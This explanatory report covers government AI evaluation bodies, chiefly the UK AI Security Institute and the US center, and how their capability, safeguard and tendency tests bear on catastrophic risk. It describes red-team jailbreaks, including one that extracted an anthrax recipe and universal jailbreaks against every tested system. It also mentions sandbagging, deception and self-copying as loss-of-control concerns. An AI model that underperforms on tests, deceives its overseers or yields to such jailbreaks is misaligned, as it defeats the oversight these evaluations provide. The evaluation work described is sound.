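# Government-run evaluations of AI models as evidence about capabilities and catastrophic risk

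## What government evaluations are and who runs them

Government evaluations of AI models are structured tests that public bodies run on the most advanced AI systems. They are mainly meant to find out whether those systems could help someone cause mass harm or could act beyond human control. The United Kingdom and the United States created the first two such bodies in November 2023. At least nine others have followed, counting the European Union's as one.

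In a typical test, a developer gives the public body access to an unreleased model. The developer may switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Civil servants then set the model tasks and record how far it gets. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. One of the institute's tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

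An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the frontier models of 2023 would not qualify now. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and carries out a task over many steps without someone guiding each one. The same model can be tested both on written questions and as an agent, and the two results may be only weakly related.

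Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power. It matters because a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and filtering its answers. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, mainly from biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI acting beyond human control.

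### Can it, would it, and do the safeguards hold?

The network attack tests capability, meaning what the model can do when it tries, so testers want to hinder the model as little as possible.

Testing safeguards requires leaving a model's protections on and having the testers play the attacker. The New York Times watched one such test in May 2026. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax as a weapon, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team had recently got past the protections on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute reports such findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses. According to The New York Times, the institute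 has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

That record is strong evidence about safeguards but much weaker evidence about weapons. It shows that determined experts with custom software can get a model to answer. Separate capability tests are needed to establish whether the recipe was correct and whether an untrained person could follow it. The six-hour figure also applies only to this team, and a less skilled attacker might take far longer or fail.

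Tests of tendency examine what a model does when it has some freedom to choose, such as whether it would deceive the people in charge of it or resist their attempts to step in. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), in which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out its plans, groups "abilities and tendencies" together under loss of control, but a model can have an ability without a tendency to use it. For example, it may be able to copy itself to another computer but never do so unprompted. Tendencies are also hard to measure because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions the institute's experiments on detecting "sandbagging", in which a model plays down its own abilities during testing.

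The distinction between capability and safeguard results matters most when people combine them to judge risk. A weak model poses little danger even without safeguards, but a very capable one may be safe to offer only as long as its safeguards work. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the right hardware can run it and remove its refusals, so the capability result matters more for those models.

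### The UK institute

The AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The government first set up a Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, Sunak launched the institute as a more permanent body at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

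DSIT gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The early tests were to cover four areas:

- abilities that could help malicious users, for instance in cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and harm to democracy
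- the strength of safeguards and of security around the model
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene

The scope has since narrowed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the body would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the name better fitted its focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The research areas that the institute now gives as examples on its website do not include bias, which was prominent in 2023. They still include several forms of loss of control, and the influence of AI on people's views.

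By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, by Beaumont's count. It has roughly 100 employees according to The New York Times, but its own website says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists policy and operations teams separately. Staff come from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Below the senior leadership, the maximum salary is £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but very low for the field, and many of the staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. The institute has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

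In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and moved the AI Security Institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute as its chief technology officer while advising the prime minister, stepped back at the end of September to become vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been interim director. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

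### The US center and its three names

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration created the body as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published tests.

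The center received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Fox Business). The next day, NIST revised its general AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. The exact day the center was renamed is unclear, but it almost certainly fell in the six weeks after the order, because an Associated Press story of 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), on ABC News, already used the new name and said that the old one had applied "until recently".

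The center's mandate, which NIST publishes under the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mixes safety testing with industrial policy. The center is the industry's main point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, and represents US interests abroad against what the mandate calls burdensome regulation. The mandate does not name loss of control, which was one of the four original areas in the UK. Its wording would allow the center to evaluate that risk, but a body with little money will tend to start with the risks on its list.

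The center is small. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the UK institute's staff at more than three times the center's, which implies that the center has a few dozen people. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned in 2026.

### Reconciling the budgets

Published comparisons of the US and UK budgets look inconsistent. An Associated Press story on ABC News puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says the UK institute has almost six times as much.

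Most of the gap comes from a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for the center, and the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for upgrading government technology, lent it another $10 million across two years. Transformer counts half of the loan towards 2026, and the Associated Press evidently leaves it out. The rest probably comes from the choice of year on the British side. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years after that, while the institute's website still quotes £66 million. Neither outlet shows its working, but at the autumn 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound both ratios come out right:

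| Comparison | US center | UK institute (inferred) | UK figure in dollars | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, November 2026 | $10 million, without the loan | £60 million | about $80 million | 8.0 |
| Transformer, July 2026 | $15 million, with half the loan | £66 million | about $89 million | 5.9 |

The two accounts agree on the facts. The $15 million figure better reflects what the center can spend in 2026, while $10 million is what it can count on each year. The New York Times compares $10 million for the US center "this year" with £360 million for the UK institute. The British figure must be a total over several years, so the comparison makes the gap look far wider than it is.

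Both budgets may grow. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the UK government promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026. That is as much as two years of its planned budget. In the US, as of July, a House bill would have raised the center's funding to $20 million.

### Neither body is a regulator

Neither the UK institute nor the US center can require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. DSIT said from the beginning that the institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions, and does not aim to declare any system safe. In the US, as Transformer points out, no one in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

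Testing before release therefore depends on each company's goodwill, which can change. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Burnham was asked about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

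### Other governments

Elsewhere the bodies differ a good deal in form, and most have published far less about frontier models than the UK and the US.

| Body | What it is |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and so has the law behind it |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Opened in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology |
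| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Works from a research centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years; its abbreviation, CAISI, is also the US center's second name |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced in November 2025 and opened in 2026, after officials had met leaders of the UK institute |
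| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced in January 2025; spreads its work across universities and other research bodies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Dates from February 2025; links existing Chinese research institutions and is not a single agency |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several of these governments agreed to connect their institutes in a network. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British tests of Mythos drew new interest from other countries. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) named France, Germany and Canada among the UK's intended partners.

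## Why governments pay for their own tests

Rishi Sunak argued for public testing when he closed the Bletchley summit in November 2023. He said that until then only the companies developing new AI models had tested their safety, and "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". He added that many of the companies agreed. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) includes supportive statements from two of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called governments' capacity to measure AI systems critical to managing the risks, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed the UK's new AI Safety Institute. The companies risked little by supporting the institute, since it would have no power over their products.

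### The British case

DSIT made the fuller case in its founding paper for the institute. It had four main arguments:

- Developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency.
- Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results.
- Tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have.
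- Governments can't make good policy on a technology that they don't understand.

The first two reasons justify having testers who are independent of the companies, but a university or a charity could fill that role. Secrecy is a reason for the state to do some of the testing itself. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and who might attempt them, but checking whether a chatbot gives biased advice requires no secret information. The argument about policy would hold even if outside groups ran excellent tests, because officials would still have to understand the results.

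The institute's mission is to "minimise surprise", so it has to test the strongest models as they appear, before anyone suspects a particular danger. In her foreword to the paper, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", meaning that rapid progress had caught people unprepared. DSIT hoped that evaluations would give early warning of the most worrying risks, but warned that they might not find the full extent of a model's abilities.

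DSIT also thought a public body could act as a go-between. Competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what AI companies can tell each other, and the institute could pass on safety information that rivals would not share directly.

The AI Security Institute later made a more modest claim for state testing. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed in 2025, lists the benefits of outside testing as checking companies' claims, helping developers improve their safeguards, advancing the science and keeping governments informed. The institute credited these benefits to any independent tester, public or private, and named only one more for state bodies, their expertise in national security. By December 2025 ministers were also citing public trust. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the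 institute's results as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation".

### How the American reason changed

The US government's first reason for testing AI models was safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the new institute would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust". It would evaluate advanced models, develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study both emerging risks and known harms. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, argued in a May 2024 department statement that "safety fosters innovation".

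Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, gave a different account in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but national security was also his own main reason for testing. The center's NIST page still lists the tasks he set, almost word for word. They drop the 2023 task of authenticating AI-generated content and add the work on foreign models.

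The center's focus on "demonstrable risks" fits awkwardly with early warning. If the phrase means risks that someone has already demonstrated, the center's warnings would always come late, but if it means risks that a good test could demonstrate, it rules out very little.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to the British argument. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised it for recognising that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks. But the plan also told the center to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censor their answers (Steptoe, *National Security and the AI Action Plan*), a task that has little to do with catastrophe.

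The case for testing Chinese models is stronger, because their developers are unlikely to sign agreements with Washington and nobody can count on the safeguards of open-weight models. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* says that companies in a hurry can neglect protection, and cites some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek did. According to NIST, the center tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

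Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 change mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carson was right about the core mission, since the center kept testing American models by agreement with their developers. Carvao's reading fits the center's other work, which moved from trust to foreign competitors.

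In 2026 the emphasis moved again, to cyber defence. In May, the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The agreements were still partly motivated by competition. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among their purposes.

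In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Those abilities alone determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model", which the government asks to see early. A model that was unusually helpful with dangerous biology but mediocre at hacking would therefore not be covered, although the center could still test it under its own agreements.

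The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. That shift can leave a gap in testing, because a test of hacking skill gives little evidence of whether a model would break into a network without being asked. Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that the administration settled the details of its cyber tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

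### Could private non-profits do this work?

Some independent groups already test AI models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* gives the example of METR, a research nonprofit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and publishes its findings. But METR relies on the companies for access and accepts computing credits from them, and evaluators without such a relationship often can't get full access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes safety claims as resting entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies choose. That is true of much private testing, but "entirely" is too strong because there are also public tests.

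Public money would solve part of this problem, and a government can pay for tests without running them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed using federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers work under government contract and have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

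Liu's proposal weakens DSIT's claim that only governments can run national security tests. The tests need people with security clearance and a secure place to work, which a contractor can provide. The state would still have to decide who may see secret information and what to do about the results, and Liu would leave the final decision on each model to federal agencies. The best remaining argument for government-employed testers is probably that a ministry buying all its tests from outside could gradually lose the people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

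### The comparison with car crash tests

Governments already run safety tests in other industries. The Associated Press story on ABC News describes AI testing as very different from the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars with dummies inside into walls. Government researchers then analyse the data, share it with the public and set national safety standards.

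Unlike crash testing, AI testing in the US and the UK has no fixed product and no legal standard, and the hazard is known for only some risks.

Hacking comes closest to a known hazard, because testers can build a network and watch whether a model gets in. Biological weapons are harder to test for, because people understand the harm but testers can't safely try out the whole route to it. The AI Security Institute uses safer substitute tasks, and must then show that they are good substitutes. There is no agreed test for loss of control, since nobody knows quite what it would look like.

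A crash test also applies to every car of the same design, but an AI model can change after its test, as can the tools and software used with it. The institute lists model updates, new tools such as web search, and extra training for a particular field among its reasons to test again. Outsiders can also increase a model's abilities without any change by the developer, for example by publishing better software for running it as an agent.

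The missing legal standard may be the easiest to supply. Trump's order explicitly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license. The White House had not released the order's voluntary framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so the public could not use it as a standard either. But Kevin Frazier noted in a Lawfare interview that the US arguably had no formal governance of cars until the 1950s or 1960s, and that some insurers were crash-testing cars before the federal government did. AI could follow the same order, with tests first and law later. AI models keep changing, however, so a lasting standard would need repeated tests, whereas a car maker can rely on one design for years.

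### False assurance

A government's name on a test may reassure people more than it should. To try to prevent this in Britain, DSIT ruled out declaring any system safe, and the institute wrote that the science was too young for certification.

Ministers have been less careful. The UK government factsheet promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier systems can and cannot do. Tests are better evidence of what a system can do than of what it cannot, because a low score may reflect weak elicitation. The factsheet also calls the results "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI, a claim about the government that could also encourage people to trust the models.

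The best reply to the worry that government tests give false assurance is that a test can reveal a danger without certifying that a model is safe. If testers discover that a model can break into a corporate network, that finding is useful even if they missed other dangers. Ending government tests also wouldn't end false assurance, because people would still hear from the companies, which have more reason than governments to reassure them.

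This reply works well when testers publish unfavorable results, but poorly when they publish nothing. A company can then still mention that a government body tested its model, and readers may assume that the model passed. The halt in US publication makes that mistake more likely.

### Testing by permission

The report that Anthropic had withheld a model from the UK institute showed how fragile voluntary access is. The Congressional Research Service sees three possible gaps in the American arrangement: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks. If the companies with the most to hide were also the most likely to refuse testing, the published results would make the industry look safer than it is.

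One argument for voluntary testing is that a company can refuse a test but can't control the score. Companies also benefit, because testers report weaknesses that developers can then fix. Open-weight models can be tested without permission, so the center could test GLM-5.2 whatever Z.ai thought. Governments may also have other powers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities.

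This defence is fairly convincing for any single test, but less so over several years, because testers who will want access to the next model have a reason not to embarrass its developer. Only a legal right of access would remove that reason. Richard Marles, then Australia's deputy prime minister, made a similar point at Bletchley when he said voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

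### Ministries with other goals

The US center belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business. Lutnick wanted it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation and to help secure US dominance of international standards. A finding that a Chinese model is weak or insecure serves those goals, unlike a finding that an American model is dangerous. This is a good reason to want outsiders to check the center's comparisons, though it doesn't show that its results are biased. The British institute began with a milder version of the same conflict, because DSIT expected its safety work to increase the use of AI in the UK.

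One reply is Raimondo's argument that customers won't trust unsafe products, so a department that wants sales should want honest tests. That is more persuasive for faults that customers notice than for rare catastrophes, which would mostly harm other people. A stronger reply is that any organization that might run the tests has its own interests. Security agencies tend to be secretive, and nonprofits need donors. Moving the tests to a security agency can also concentrate power. Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, and Liu objected that the same official also sets the standard, with no outside check to catch errors. Separating those roles would improve credibility more than choosing a different department would.

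The US government has been moving its AI testing center under closer White House control. The center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, and by October the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a richer center under closer White House control would probably run better tests but find it harder to publish unwelcome results.

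## From a test score to a judgement about risk

A test produces a score, but the officials who read it want to know about a danger. Getting from the score to a judgement about the danger takes a chain of inferences. The chain starts with a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI ability could lead to real harm, including who would cause it, what obstacles they would face and what help would get them past those obstacles.

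In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the UK institute, worked through the chain for hacking. Their main example is a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The next step is a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance that should trigger protective action. Here, a model crosses the threshold if it lets the non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, whom the institute defines as having one to three years of professional experience.

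Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they need a proxy, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. Goemans and colleagues chose capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to find a short piece of text hidden in a computer system. To decide what counts as a high score, testers would ideally have human non-experts and apprentices attempt the same puzzles with only internet search to help them, then use their results to set the threshold.

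Each link can fail. The puzzles may leave out whatever makes a real attack hard, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on. Some methods of attack are secret, so a risk model written without government help may miss them. Entirely new kinds of attack are a bigger problem, because nobody can write a test for them in advance.

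Goemans and colleagues save work by testing the easiest attacks first. They argue that if a model can't help a beginner with a simple attack, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This inference is reasonable within one type of attack but risky across several, since the AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. Also, a model that often makes mistakes might be useless to a beginner but still save an expert a lot of time.

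The AI Security Institute wants to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, which would make a bad result harder to explain away. Some companies already have thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The following month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. Crossing a threshold therefore does not necessarily prevent a release, and OpenAI was right to warn of the risk before it had proof.

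### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 200 novices a year seriously try to hack a water company. Without AI, 1% of them would succeed, compared with 4% if they had a capable model with no safeguards, an increase of 3 percentage points. Suppose also that the safeguards fail in 10% of attempts. The model then adds 200 × 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.6 successful attacks a year to the two that would have happened anyway.

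All the numbers here are invented, but changing them shows how the parts interact:

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Safeguards fail | Rise in chance of success | Extra successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 10% | 3 points | 0.6 |
| Someone publishes a way past the safeguards | 200 | 100% | 3 points | 6 |
| A much more capable model, same safeguards | 200 | 10% | 15 points | 3 |
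| A weak model with no safeguards | 200 | 100% | 0.1 points | 0.2 |

Capability tests and trials with people help to estimate how much a model raises the chance of success, and safeguard tests help to estimate how often protections fail. The number of attempts has to come from police and intelligence work, because testing a model can't measure it, and it could grow if AI makes hacking look easier. Multiplying these three numbers also assumes that the people who beat the safeguards are typical novices, when they are probably more skilled than others who try.

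Real safeguards often slow people down without stopping them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which again has co-authors from the UK institute, includes this delay in a fuller model. It considers novices with less than $30,000 and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. Yearly risk is a × D × the average of p(t), where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The average is taken over how long different people are willing to keep trying. The risk that the AI model adds is the yearly risk with it minus the yearly risk without it.

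Safeguards enter as a delay. If a novice sends Q useful requests a day and needs E(r) days to get r of them past the safeguards, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

For example, a novice who sends five requests a day would need 20 days to get 100 answers from an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who gives up sooner never reaches it. (These numbers are invented too.)

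Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and accept that some of its assumptions are false. Goemans and colleagues had avoided numerical risk thresholds because they thought numbers would make the field look more rigorous than it was. Both positions are defensible. The calculation is useful for finding which input matters most, or whether a new safeguard is worth adding, but a claim that a model adds exactly 0.6 attacks a year would deserve little trust.

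### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has the ability to do so under those conditions, but if a model fails, testers learn only that their set-up did not bring the ability out.

A model that can sometimes do a task may still fail every run by chance. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p after n failures is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 26% for 10 runs, 3% for 100 runs and 1% for 300 runs.

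The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarised two years of testing in December 2025, used ten runs per task as its standard. A model that succeeds one time in 20 would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time, but an attacker who could try 50 times with that model would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute mostly reports averages across many tasks, which are more reliable than a score of zero on any one task, but a single dangerous task can matter more than the average.

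The bound also holds only for the same task and set-up. If a model fails a hundred times with a bad prompt, the failures are mainly evidence about the prompt. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't give them extra training and doesn't always build custom tools or use as much computing power as it could. A model could also underperform on purpose.

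Testers can make the opposite mistake by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score. To avoid this, the institute tunes prompts on a separate set of tasks.

Testers can partly remedy false negatives by giving credit for completing part of a task, since a model that gets halfway through an attack is a clearer warning than one that can't start. They can also set thresholds low, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, so that a modest underestimate does no harm. This causes more false alarms, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overcautious tests would burden companies and "risk 'crying wolf'".

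### Three tiers of testing

Thorough testing of every model in every area would take too long, so the institute uses quick tests to decide where to look harder. In October 2024 it described a pilot with three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | The starting point |
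| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | One to two weeks | Light tests suggest a relevant improvement on the previous best models in an area of concern |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying results from the standard tier |

The weak point is the light tier, which the institute describes as having low accuracy. If the automated tests miss an ability, nobody runs the better tests that might have found it. The institute treats this as an open scientific question. Comparing each model with the previous best could also miss a dangerous ability that builds up through a series of small improvements, which a fixed threshold would catch.

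Testing a model through all three tiers in turn would take more than a month. To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts the outline of its results before it gets access to a model. This also makes it harder for testers to choose which results to emphasize after seeing the scores.

### How well safeguards hold

A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a system's safeguards for many different harmful requests. By December 2025, the institute had found at least one for every system it had tested. The answers its testers obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

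Some models had become much harder to break. In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading model, but more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) had reported that basic prompts broke the safeguards of earlier models immediately.

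The 40-fold figure compares only two models, and the safeguards on both eventually failed. Simple, widely available techniques still broke the safeguards on other recent models, and safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably better protected, with differences in capability explaining only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that resistance depended mainly on how much effort developers put into their defences.

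Seven hours is also far less than the weeks that Clymer and colleagues expect a serious attempt to take. Even a novice would need no time to find a technique that a skilled person had already published. The benefit of a weakness being hard to find therefore depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes it. A fix to an open-weight model can't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that this worked in tests on open-weight protein models in October 2026, though further training might undo it.

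In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do more of the searching, the hours experts need to find a jailbreak may become a poor measure of security.

In June the institute tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model with hacking abilities close to those of Mythos. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that within a few hours the testers got past the safeguards for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they also got the model to take some harmful actions over several steps, but not to complete a long attack. The institute warned that these were interim results from a short testing period and that the times were not comparable with those for other models. Adding Fable 5 to the earlier pair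 would therefore not give a reliable trend.

Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found another way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government temporarily restricted the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the technique had exposed little danger, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. If Anthropic's comparison was fair, the safeguards' failure raised the chance of success in the worked example's terms by close to zero, which shows why a count of jailbreaks is a poor measure of risk. Anthropic has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find.

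Anthropic also reported that the US center had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with the British result, since safeguards can be strong by industry standards and still fail against government experts within days. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

The other leading developers also report progress. On OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Filters and account bans should reduce that chance, while an attacker who learns from each refusal would raise it.

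### Why the institute won't call a model safe

The institute refuses to declare any system safe largely because a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. A safety certificate would be justified only if every important test existed and every failure reflected a real lack of ability, and a new jailbreak could still make it outdated.

Testing bodies also have a political reason not to declare a model safe. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on the model's benefits, as Goemans and colleagues point out, and capability tests don't measure those. A body that declared a model safe would be deciding on the public's behalf how much risk the model's benefits justify.

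The institute has instead encouraged developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that such arguments are common in nuclear power and aviation. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a process in which the author of a safety case sends it to critics, who either return it with objections or pass it on to the decision-maker.

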